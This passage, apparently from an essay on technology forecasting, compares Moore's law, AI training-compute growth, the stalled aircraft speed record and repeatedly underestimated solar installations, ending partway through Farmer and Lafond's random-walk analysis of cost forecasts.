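But Moore predicted that the slowdown would not begin until about 1980. Intel was about to announce a CCD memory with four times the capacity and was working on another with sixteen times, which would have kept the industry on the old curve for a while. Neither became a commercial product, because engineers discovered that stray particles from the packaging material could erase data, and CCDs were especially sensitive to them. Growth slowed immediately, as the breakdown of past gains had implied. Moore concluded that he had had "too much information"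 when he made the 1975 forecast.

After that, the two remaining sources of improvement were finer lines and larger chips. By 1995 the gains from finer lines had followed almost the same exponential for 35 years, and chip size had grown only slightly more slowly than before.

### How well the law fitted the chips

Progress looks smoother than it was, partly because people chose the data and changed the definition. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips between 1965 and 1968. He explained in 1979 that it was hard to find any product from those years that came close to the potential limit. Leaving those years out made sense on a chart of the best that factories could do. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the chart in two magazines, where it appeared as a plain record of how complex chips had become, and readers saw nearly 20 years of uninterrupted growth.

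What the law measured also changed. In 1965 it was the number of components that minimized cost. By 1975 it was the number of components on the most complex chips on the market, and in the 1980s people often applied the law to memory chips alone. A popular version has computer performance doubling every 18 months. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* traces it to Dave House of Intel, who combined the growth in transistor numbers with their increasing speed. Moore denied ever saying 18 months.

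Memory chips allow a cleaner test because their design changed little. Across 43 memory chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, density doubled about every 26 months. This trend explains 76% of the variation in density, so individual chips often fell well above or below it. The trend was real and lasted a long time, but nobody in 1965 had stated it in the form that later proved accurate. Anyone judging AI forecasts by the same standard should choose the measure beforehand.

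### Why chips kept improving

Moore pointed out that shrinking a transistor improved nearly everything about it at once, whereas most engineering involves trade-offs. The open-hearth furnace, for example, made better steel than Bessemer's converter but burned more fuel.

In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard gave the rules for shrinking transistors. If engineers make a transistor 30% smaller in every dimension and cut its voltage by 30%, it takes up about half the area. The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance (the charge that the transistor stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance shrinks along with size, so the energy falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or 34% of its old level. The smaller transistor can also switch about 1.4 times as often, so it uses about 49% as much power as before. Twice as many transistors fit in the same space, each using half the power, so the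 chip runs no hotter.

Customers kept finding uses for the extra transistors. By 1995 a memory chip with over four million of them cost less than a single transistor had in 1960, and people bought enough chips to pay for the next generation of factories.

The chip industry also used the forecast as a schedule. A new generation of chips requires new lenses, chemicals and machines from many suppliers, and each supplier would lose money by being ready years before the others. The US Semiconductor Industry Association published a roadmap with target dates, which in 1995 ran to 2010. The Computer History Museum describes Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy for this reason.

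Companies that fell behind lost sales to competitors. Around 1980, American memory makers tried to introduce several new techniques at once for their 64K chips and ran into delays. A few years earlier, the whole generation of chips would have come out late. But Japanese companies had improved their existing designs instead, reached the market almost two years sooner and took most of it.

### The cost of a steady pace

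Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that keeping transistor numbers growing at the pace of Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. Chip density grew at about the same rate throughout, so research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its 1971 level by 2014, a decline of 6.8% a year. At that rate it halves about every ten years, compared with the 13 years that Fisher and Severini cite for the economy as a whole.

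The figure of 18 depends on which research Bloom and colleagues count. They get a factor of 8 if they weight each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26 with a broader count. Intel alone gives 347, but it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects Intel's own growth. The estimate would be too high if the early records missed a lot of research. On the other hand, Bloom and colleagues assume that Moore's law never slowed, and any slowdown would make the fall in productivity larger. Even the lowest estimate is eightfold, so it is hard to doubt that productivity fell.

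Equipment costs rose even faster than research. Moore recalled that a typical machine for Intel's first factory cost about $12,000 in 1968, and he expected one to cost $12 million by the late 1990s. The newer machine processed no more wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) per hour, although each wafer had 16 times the area. According to The Chip Letter, the most advanced printing machine had a reported price of $275 million by the end of 2023.

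This record can support either side of the argument about AI. Exponential growth continued despite falling research productivity because the industry raised its research effort by about 7% a year for over four decades. But it could do this only while customers paid for the growing amount of research.

### Predictions that failed

Many predictions that Moore's law would end concerned lithography, the process of printing a circuit pattern onto silicon with light. Lenses struggle to print details much smaller than the wavelength of the light, so engineers could always see a limit ahead. *FAB Expectations*, a 2008 article in the magazine of SPIE, the international optics society, dates the first predictions of the end of optical lithography to the late 1970s, when the limit was supposed to be around 1 micron, a thousandth of a millimetre. Some companies expected the method to be useless by the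 mid-1980s and developed expensive replacements, but factories went on to print details smaller than 1 micron with light.

Moore had been one of the doubters then, and in 1995 he doubted again, seeing no way for conventional optics to print details smaller than 0.18 microns. By 2008 chipmakers were printing details of 0.037 microns, about a fifth of that size. They had switched to shorter-wavelength light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. To go smaller still, they split one pattern across two exposures. Later they adopted extreme ultraviolet light, although in 2008 experts wondered whether machines could produce enough of it to be economical.

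Lithographers came to joke that the end of their method was always seven years away, and Mark Bohr of Intel similarly said that the end of Moore's law was always ten years away.

Moore also worried about money in 1995. If the chip industry kept growing at its historical rate, it would make up 1% of the world economy by about 2005 and 10% by 2025. That seemed absurd, so he expected finance to control the pace of progress. The industry's growth did slow, and The Chip Letter estimates that chipmakers' revenue was only about 0.25% of world output in 2023. But transistor counts kept rising, in part because fewer companies divided the cost among themselves. More than 20 companies competed to make lithography machines in the early 1980s, and only three still made the most advanced ones in 2008. Many chip companies closed their factories and sent their designs to specialist manufacturers, called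 foundries.

The people who made these predictions knew the industry as well as anyone, and the barriers they described were real for the methods of the time. But they underestimated how many solutions a rich industry would find once it had a reason to look. Future predictions could still be right. A nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre, is only about five silicon atoms wide, and according to a calculation in SPIE's article, details shrinking by 30% every two years would reach roughly that size by the mid-2040s.

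### The end of free power savings

Dennard's rules stopped working in the 2000s, while the number of transistors was still growing on schedule. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues assembled data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers and found that voltage had never fallen as fast as the rules required. Companies kept it at 5 volts until the 1990s, then lowered it only in proportion to the square root of transistor size. Once transistors shrank below 0.13 microns, voltage fell even more slowly. Power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005, and chips became difficult to cool.

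The causes were physical. Transistors do not work well much below 1 volt, according to the blog Shape of Code, and an insulating layer thinner than seven atoms leaks a lot of current. Designers had already raised clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, far beyond what faster transistors alone allowed, and continuing to do so would have overheated the chip. Danowitz and colleagues find that clock speeds stagnated after 2000, while others date the end of Dennard's rules to 2006 or 2007.

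Transistor counts alone don't show this, but ordinary users noticed it because programs no longer sped up automatically with each new processor. Chipmakers used the additional transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only if a program can do many things at once. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplications that can run at the same time, so AI was one of the fields that could make best use of such chips.

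### The state of Moore's law in 2026

Industry leaders disagree about whether Moore's law still holds. In September 2022, Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chip company Nvidia, called it dead, and Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, called it "alive and well". By the end of 2023, Gelsinger thought that doubling took closer to three years, which means growth of about 26% a year instead of the 41% that comes from doubling every two years.

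The industry's roadmap has the same kind of disagreement. Its 2023 edition forecasts that features will go on shrinking for ten years or more. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the roadmap, had said in 2020 that lithography would reach its limit around 2029, after which chipmakers could add density only by stacking layers of transistors. (Names such as "5-nanometre" are of little help in judging how close the limit is. On such a chip the gates of neighbouring transistors are 48 nanometres apart.)

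The clearest break from Moore's law is in cost, the subject of Moore's original article. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's leading chips, does not publish its prices, but HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* collects estimates from the trade press.

| TSMC process | Approximate year | Estimated price per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 |
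| 28 nm | 2014 | $3,000 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 |
| 2 nm (N2) | 2025 | $30,000 |
| 1.6 nm (A16) | next generation | up to $45,000 |

The price of a wafer rose by half in the first decade, while the number of transistors per wafer multiplied many times, so each transistor became much cheaper. Between the 28 nm process and A16, the price rises 15-fold, so a wafer would have to hold 15 times as many working transistors just to keep the cost of each the same.

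Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that the cost per transistor is no longer falling. Manufacturing a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 with the 5 nm process. Bajarin expects this to rise to about $11 with A16, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. These are manufacturing costs for one type of chip, whereas HWCooling's figures are prices and include TSMC's profit. The two accounts also date the change differently. According to HWCooling, transistors have not been getting cheaper over the past decade. Bajarin thinks costs were roughly flat for years, with small improvements up to the 3 nm process, and are only now clearly rising.

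Bajarin adds that chipmakers might have paused, or at least slowed drastically, if AI companies had not been willing to pay the higher prices. Spending by AI companies now funds much of what remains of Moore's law, which earlier made computing cheap enough for AI.

Buyers of AI chips still get more performance for their money each year. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Another Epoch AI estimate puts the longer-run rate at about 30% a year.

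Performance per dollar can rise while transistors get more expensive because designers do more with each transistor. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, calculated that single chips had become more than a thousand times faster at running AI models in a decade. Better manufacturing contributed a factor of only 2.5, while storing numbers with fewer digits contributed a factor of more than 15. The Chip Letter raises the possibility that such gains are one-offs, and the gain from using fewer digits surely has a limit, since a number needs at least one binary digit.

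### AI training compute grows much faster

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, has grown much faster than Moore's law. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it doubled every 5 to 6 months between 2010 and 2024. Epoch AI expresses the same trend as growth of 4 to 5 times a year. At that rate, compute increases between one million and ten million times over ten years, compared with 32 times for the number of transistors under Moore's law.

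The pace has continued since, and Epoch AI now estimates fivefold growth per year since 2020 for the leading language models. But companies have disclosed less about their largest models since early 2025, so the most recent part of the trend is less certain.

Epoch AI also separated this growth into three parts, much as Moore did for chips in 1975. The figures cover leading models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
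|---|---|---|
| More chips in each training run | 1.69 times | about two-fifths |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | about a third |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | about a quarter |

(The parts multiply, so the shares compare their logarithms. Their product is 3.6, a bit below the 4.2 that Epoch AI gets by measuring compute directly, because data on some models are incomplete.)

Of the three, only faster chips resemble Moore's law. Chip speed grows 1.41 times a year, which happens to equal a doubling every two years. The rest of the growth comes from using more chips and running them for longer.

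Spending data give a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5 times a year. Combined with the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar, this implies that compute grows 5.2 times a year, close to the measured rate. Higher spending would then account for about three-quarters of the growth. The cost trend is uncertain, and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts it at 2.4 times a year since 2016. On either estimate, spending has grown faster than chip performance per dollar.

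AI's compute trend is faster than Moore's law but therefore shouldn't be expected to last as long. For decades, Moore's law gave customers more transistors for the same money, whereas AI companies get most of their growth in compute by spending more. A company's budget can't grow 2.4 or 3.5 times a year for 50 years.

Better algorithms are a separate source of AI progress that Moore's law leaves out, since it covers only the number of components. They have cut the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability roughly tenfold every two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Training compute also grows 4 to 5 times a year, so the combined effect is like having 13 to 16 times as much compute each year with the old algorithms. The combined figure is rougher than either part, since an algorithm that saves a lot on small models may save less on large ones.

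### Which sources of growth can continue

Of the sources of growth in training compute, longer training runs will probably be exhausted first. A company that trains one model for years finishes with outdated chips and methods, so a competitor that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats a year as the practical maximum, which training runs would reach around 2029 if the trend continues. Growth in training compute would then slow to about 2.4 times a year, a doubling every nine or ten months. Moore foresaw the same kind of slowdown in 1975, when engineers' clever designs had used up the empty space on a chip.

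Companies could make up for slower chip improvement by buying chips faster, but the industry's total supply would then limit them. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry as a whole.

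Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the investment budgets of the biggest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Epoch AI counts AI investment more broadly and expects it to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. This investment takes up most of the cloud companies' operating profits. Once the leading developers can no longer gain share, quadrupling their computing power every year would require total spending to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Moore made a very similar calculation about the chip industry in 1995, and that industry's growth did slow.

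AI companies are still increasing their spending on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. There are also no signs that demand is saturated. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing three- to fourfold. The price of renting an AI chip rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026.

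Securing power and building data centres take time. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects capacity in the low double digits in 2027, which would slow growth from three times a year to about 2.5. A one-gigawatt data centre, which needs about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build, so companies have already had to plan most of the capacity they will use in 2028. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta plans to have a site with the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Memory is also scarce. Bajarin reports that customers have already claimed nearly all the supply, into 2028, of the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

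Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030, and does not expect progress to stop if spending then levels off. With flat budgets and training runs of a fixed length, training compute would still grow as chips improved, by 30 to 50% a year on recent trends. That is about the pace of Moore's law, and a small fraction of the growth rate AI developers are used to. Most further progress would have to come from better algorithms. Nobody knows of a limit on those, but researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, so slower growth in computing power could slow this work too.

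## Aircraft speed and solar power: a trend that stopped and one that did not

Astral Codex Ten uses aircraft speed and solar power as examples, and both look simpler than computer chips. The official speed record for jet aircraft has stood since 1976. In 2017 and 2018, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published scenarios in which the world kept installing roughly 100 gigawatts (billions of watts) of solar panels a year. The world installed more than 600 gigawatts in 2025.

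### The speed record by decade

The first official airspeed record, set in 1906, was 41 km/h. The table shows the official record at the end of each decade, leaving out rocket planes.

| End of | Record (km/h) | Gain over the decade | Aircraft | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 77 | – | Blériot XI | piston |
| 1919 | 204 | 165% | Deperdussin (flown in 1913) | piston |
| 1929 | 576 | 182% | Supermarine S.6 seaplane | piston |
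| 1939 | 755 | 31% | Messerschmitt Me 209 | piston |
| 1949 | 1,080 | 43% | F-86 Sabre | jet |
| 1959 | 2,456 | 127% | F-106 Delta Dart | jet |
| 1969 | 3,332 | 36% | YF-12A | jet |
| 1979 | 3,530 | 6% | SR-71 Blackbird | jet |
| 2026 | 3,530 | 0% | SR-71 Blackbird | jet |

In 1939 aircraft speed looked like an S-curve nearing its ceiling, and for propeller aircraft it was. A propeller's tips move faster than the aircraft because they spin as well as travel forward. As they approach the speed of sound (about 1,225 km/h at sea level), shock waves form on the blades and waste the engine's power. The current speed record for piston-engined aircraft, set in 2017, is 855 km/h, only 13% faster than the Me 209 flew 78 years earlier.

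Jet engines have no propeller; they compress air, burn fuel in it and push the exhaust out of the back. In November 1945 a Gloster Meteor flew at 976 km/h, and the record started climbing again. The steep rise in drag near the speed of sound then held jets back, and nobody set a new record between 1948 and 1952. Thinner wings and afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, helped jets overcome this drag. In March 1956 a single flight by the Fairey Delta 2 raised the record by 38%.

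The last two record holders, the YF-12A and the SR-71, were closely related Lockheed designs. At full speed, their engines sent much of the air around the compressor and straight to the afterburner, so they worked partly like a ramjet, which relies on its forward speed to compress the air.

The rise from 41 to 3,530 km/h was therefore a series of S-curves, much as Kurzweil describes for computing, but no new curve followed the last one. From 1955 to 1965 the record grew by almost 10% a year, and a forecaster who extended that pace would have expected jets to reach orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, before 1990. A forecaster in 1939 who extended the slowdown of the 1930s would have underestimated later speeds.

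### Why nobody has beaten the SR-71

Heat is the main physical obstacle to faster aircraft. When air stops against an aircraft's nose or inside its engine, it heats to T × (1 + 0.2 M²), where T is the absolute temperature of the surrounding air and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High in the atmosphere, T is about 217 kelvin, or −56 °C. An ordinary airliner at Mach 0.85 warms the air only to −25 °C. At Mach 2 the air reaches 117 °C, which is close to the most that aluminium can withstand over years of service. At the SR-71's record speed, around Mach 3.3, it reaches about 420 °C, so Lockheed built the aircraft mostly of titanium. At Mach 5 it exceeds 1,000 °C.

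The heat also limits the engine. A jet's compressor heats the incoming air further, and the turbine behind it can withstand only so much heat. The hotter the incoming air, the less fuel the engine can burn before the turbine fails. The SR-71's engines could take in air at up to 427 °C, and the record flight came very close to that limit.

Drag makes each further gain in speed harder to achieve. In air of a given density, drag grows with the square of speed and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube, so flying 10% faster takes 33% more power. Pilots can climb into thinner air to reduce drag, but wings need air for lift and jet engines need it to burn fuel.

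All of this makes it hard, but not impossible, to fly faster than 3,530 km/h. In the 1950s Lockheed's uncrewed X-7, a ramjet test vehicle, flew at about 4,600 km/h, which is above the limit of about 3,500 km/h that Astral Codex Ten gives for ramjets. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic all the way through.

Rocket planes had been faster than jets for decades. Rockets carry their own oxygen, so they have no compressor to overheat and can fly where the air is very thin. The German Me 163 secretly reached 1,004 km/h in 1941, a speed that no official record beat until 1947. William Knight flew the X-15 at 7,274 km/h in 1967, nine years before the SR-71 set its record at less than half that speed. The Space Shuttle re-entered the atmosphere at 28,228 km/h in 1981. When the plateau begins therefore depends on which aircraft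 are counted. On a chart of all crewed winged craft, the record nearly quadruples between 1967 and 1981, although that chart would have been little help in predicting how fast passengers would be able to travel.

Demand explains more of the plateau than physics does. The main customers for very fast aircraft were air forces, and by the 1960s they had alternatives. A ballistic missile delivers a bomb far faster than an aircraft can, and a satellite takes photographs without risking a pilot. The US government cancelled a Mach 3 bomber, the B-70, in 1961. The SR-71 set the 1976 record 12 years after its first flight, and no faster successor was on order.

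Airlines had even less reason to pay for speed. Concorde, which cruised at about Mach 2, began carrying passengers in 1976, but only British Airways and Air France flew it regularly, and they retired it in 2003. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's rival project in 1971. Two years later, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which ruled out many of the best routes.

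Supersonic airliners may return. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025. That June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, and in October NASA first flew the X-59, which it built to test a quieter sonic boom. But no airline offers supersonic flights today, and Boom is designing its airliner for Mach 1.7, which is slower than Concorde, so the aircraft would not set a new speed record even if the company succeeds.

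In Scientific American's *Moore's Law* (2012), Sam Fuller of the chipmaker Analog Devices offers a different explanation. He argues that planes and cars have to deal with the physical world, including the speed of sound and the weight of passengers, whereas information has no fundamental size or weight. Three examples count against using this argument to predict that AI won't stall as aircraft speed did. The speed of sound didn't stop jets, heat did stop the rise in chips' clock speeds, and solar panels are heavy physical objects whose growth outlasted nearly every forecast.

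### Forecasts that kept levelling off

The IEA's yearly *World Energy Outlook* describes several scenarios for the world's energy supply. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra became known for a chart comparing its solar scenarios with what people actually installed. In each edition, the IEA raised the starting point to the latest figure and drew a nearly flat line from there.

| IEA publication | Yearly installations it expected | Outcome |
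|---|---|---|
| *World Energy Outlook 2017*, main scenario | about 100 GW, for two decades | 452 GW in 2023 |
| *World Energy Outlook 2018*, main scenario | a slow decline to 90 GW by 2035 | 664 GW in 2025 |
| Renewables report of 2020 | just over 90 GW in 2020 | about 135 GW in 2020 |
| *World Energy Outlook 2025*, two scenarios | an average of 540 or 650 GW to 2035 | about 550 GW likely in 2026 |

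The 2017 figure comes from Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, and the 2018 figure from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* reports the 2020 forecast. The IEA made that forecast during the pandemic, so it had some reason to keep it low. The 2025 averages are from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

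Koomey, who studies energy and technology trends, infers from the gaps between the scenarios that the IEA treated government policy as the main driver of solar power, and perhaps the only one. Koomey finds it inconsistent to conclude from this that unchanged subsidies would bring no further growth, because the same policies had produced rapid growth for a decade and the IEA's main scenario assumed that governments would renew them.

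The flat line also did not account for falling prices. Each doubling of the total number of panels ever made has cut their cost by 20 to 25%. The world had about 500 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would have multiplied this by five, or 2.3 doublings, making panels 40 to 49% cheaper. The IEA's scenario therefore implied that buyers would buy no more panels per year than before, even as the price fell by almost half.

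Forecasters had a better reason for caution, which was that solar power is intermittent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that most of the literature expected solar growth to slow because of this and because electricity is hard to store. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model had a built-in cap on intermittent sources. In the 1990s, Koomey and colleagues had found three layers of arbitrary caps in an American government energy model, which kept wind power out even in scenarios with high carbon taxes. Intermittent power was hard to use, but modellers had little basis for deciding when this would start to matter.

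### Are the scenarios predictions?

The IEA says in its defence that it never meant the scenarios as predictions. The abstract of its *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) describes them as exploring possible futures under different assumptions about existing policies. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that the current-policies scenario includes only measures that are already law or in force, which amounts to assuming that governments abandon all their other plans. The stated-policies scenario adds firmly developed policies, but doesn't assume that governments will keep their pledges.

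This is a fair defence against part of the criticism. If governments strengthen their policies every year, a scenario that assumes no further strengthening will be too low every year, even if the modellers make no mistakes. The scenario is also useful to governments because it estimates what will happen if they do nothing more.

But the fixed-policy assumption can't explain the whole error, because a forecaster can hold policies fixed and still expect cheaper panels to attract more buyers. The IEA also publishes ordinary short-term forecasts, and the one for 2020 was too low as well. Commercial analysts, whose clients pay for predictions, made the same mistake. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected in 2019 that installations would top out at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024. The world installed about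 135 GW in 2020. BloombergNEF (BNEF), a research company, forecast 124 to 157 GW for 2021 and later raised that to 160 to 209 GW.

Simply extending the exponential would have failed too. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculates that solar energy grew by 42.5% a year between 1983 and 2013, when total energy use was growing by 2.6%. At those rates solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027, but it still supplies only a few percent. The paper warns that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

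An S-curve would have been the right shape, but nobody could have determined its ceiling from the data. *Beyond 2050* (2025) fits a logistic curve to solar capacity and avoids this problem by taking future capacity from published scenarios, including the IEA's. This makes the ceiling an assumption, so the curve isn't evidence for it.

### The fall in 2026

Growth in yearly solar installations has slowed, and installations are forecast to fall in 2026. They grew 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW in 2026, down 14% from its count of 634 GW for 2025. BNEF expects 556 GW, down 15% from 655 GW.

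(The totals for 2025 differ partly because some analysts count the direct current that panels produce and others the smaller amount of alternating current that reaches the grid. Analysts also disagree about when installations last fell. The IEA calls this the first drop in over a decade, while Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) dates the previous one to 2018.)

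China accounts for the whole decline. *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (Joule Post, 2026) reports BNEF figures in which Chinese installations fall from 383 to 243 GW, while installations elsewhere rise 15%, from 272 to 313 GW. In June 2025 China stopped guaranteeing a fixed price for new solar power and made developers compete in auctions. In provinces with a lot of solar, the midday price of electricity has collapsed because all the panels produce at the same time. State-owned developers, which typically want a return of at least 6.5%, are putting off projects that no longer offer it.

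The old worry about intermittent power proved justified, but only after yearly installations had reached about six times the level at which the IEA had expected them to stay flat. BNEF's analysts, led by Jenny Chase, write that major markets are reaching saturation. After nearly two decades in which most analysts' forecasts were too low, they call 2026 "the year when the forecasts turn out to have been too optimistic." As recently as August, BNEF had forecast 649 GW for the year. The IEA was closer on the direction, expecting a slight slowdown from 2026 to 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), but the actual drop is much sharper.

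Total solar capacity is still growing quickly. Adding about 550 GW to roughly 3,000 GW is growth of 18% in a year. If yearly installations peaked in 2025, that year was also the inflection point for total capacity. On a logistic curve, the ceiling is twice the capacity at the inflection point, which here would be about 6,000 GW. But the IEA expects another 3,600 GW by 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), which would take the total past that ceiling.

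Both the IEA and BNEF expect growth to resume in 2027 and bring yearly installations back to around the 2025 level by 2030, at 632 and 658 GW respectively. These forecasts again look rather flat, but this time the forecasters can cite low midday prices and panels that operators have to switch off. In 2018 they had to assume that such problems would soon stop growth.

### How an observer could have told them apart

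The contrast between the two trends is less clear-cut than it looks because the speed record measures the performance of the single best machine, while solar installations measure output. Aviation's output kept growing after 1976, and airlines now carry several times as many passengers as they did then. The performance of solar panels has improved slowly. Ordinary silicon panels turn a bit over a fifth of the sunlight they receive into electricity, and physics limits a single-layer cell to about a third. Solar power could still grow enormously because buyers who wanted more electricity could buy more panels, whereas buying more aircraft doesn't make passengers travel faster.

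Still, an observer could have learned a lot by asking what the next step would cost and who would pay for it. In 1971, the next step in aircraft speed required new materials, new engines and billions of dollars, for a small number of aircraft. The bomber had been cancelled, Congress had just stopped funding the American airliner, and satellites were taking over reconnaissance. The speed record had stood for six years. These facts were known at the time, and they pointed to a long pause even though faster flight was physically possible.

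Solar power in 2018 showed the opposite signs. Panels got cheaper as factories made more of them, and each fall in price made solar competitive in more places, which brought in new customers without anyone having to invent a better panel. Another clue was that the forecasts had been too low year after year, when a sound method should err in both directions.

By mid-2025 the same questions had a different answer for China. Panels were still cheap, but an additional panel produced electricity mostly when it was worth little, and using that electricity at other times meant also paying for batteries and power lines. Anyone who looked only at panel prices would have missed this, as would anyone who had learned from the past 20 years to always raise the official forecast.

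AI shows some signs of both cases. The cost of training a leading model is rising steeply, as the cost of flying faster did. But demand for AI output is growing even faster, which looks more like solar power before 2025.

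## Cost records of 53 technologies: how well past trends predict

Coal, nuclear power and solar panels all generate electricity, but their costs have changed very differently. Coal's price has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-run trend. Nuclear power went into commercial use in 1956, and in the United States its electricity became two to three times as expensive over the following decades. In 2013 dollars, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 ($256 at the time) to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330.

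J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond of Oxford University start *How predictable is technological progress?* with this comparison, then imagine a sceptic who asks why solar panels shouldn't become expensive again over the next 20 years while coal becomes cheap. To answer, they tested how well a simple extrapolation would have predicted the costs of 53 technologies. Testing many technologies at once leaves less room to pick one, such as steel, aircraft or solar power, to suit an argument about AI.

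### The data and the hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond collected 66 cost records, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. The other 53 technologies improved at very different rates. The cost of producing milk fell by about 2% a year, while the cost of a transistor fell by 39% and that of DNA sequencing by 57%. Most of the records are short, often covering only 15 or 20 years.

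A hindcast is a forecast made as if from a past year, using only the data available by then. Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive years of a technology's costs, which give five yearly changes, and averaged those changes. They assumed this average change would continue for up to 20 years and compared the resulting forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year for every technology, which produced 6,391 forecasts. Six years is very little data for a 20-year forecast, but a short window let them make as many forecasts as possible.

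They wanted to know how wrong a simple forecasting method would be, and whether they could calculate the size of its errors in advance. They did not try to find the best method.

### A random walk with drift

The method works with the logarithm of cost, because a constant percentage fall then becomes a straight line. If y(t) is the logarithm of cost in year t, the model is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

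Here μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. n(t) is that year's random surprise. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. K, the standard deviation of n(t), is the typical size of a surprise. If K is 0.15, the cost at the end of a year is typically about 15% above or below what the drift alone would give.

In a random walk, a disturbance has a lasting effect on cost. If a shortage of materials makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, all later forecasts start from the higher price. Because these surprises accumulate, forecasts become less certain further ahead, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The more common method is to draw a straight line through all the past data and assume that cost will return to it after any disturbance.

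A fitted trend line and a random walk can give quite different forecasts for the next year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted a line to the cost of solar electricity up to 2009. Costs had recently risen above the line, so the forecast for the following year began with a sudden drop. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, particularly over short periods.

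### How fast the errors grow

Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from and wants to forecast τ years ahead. The forecast is today's value plus τ times the estimated drift. It can go wrong for two reasons.

Future surprises are one source of forecast error. Each year's surprise has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of K². The variances of independent surprises add up, so τ years of them contribute τK².

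The forecaster may also have estimated the drift wrongly. The estimate is an average of m yearly changes, each with variance K², so its variance is K²/m. An error in the drift repeats every year, so over τ years it is multiplied by τ and adds K²τ²/m to the variance of the forecast error.

Past and future surprises are independent, so the two contributions also add up:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

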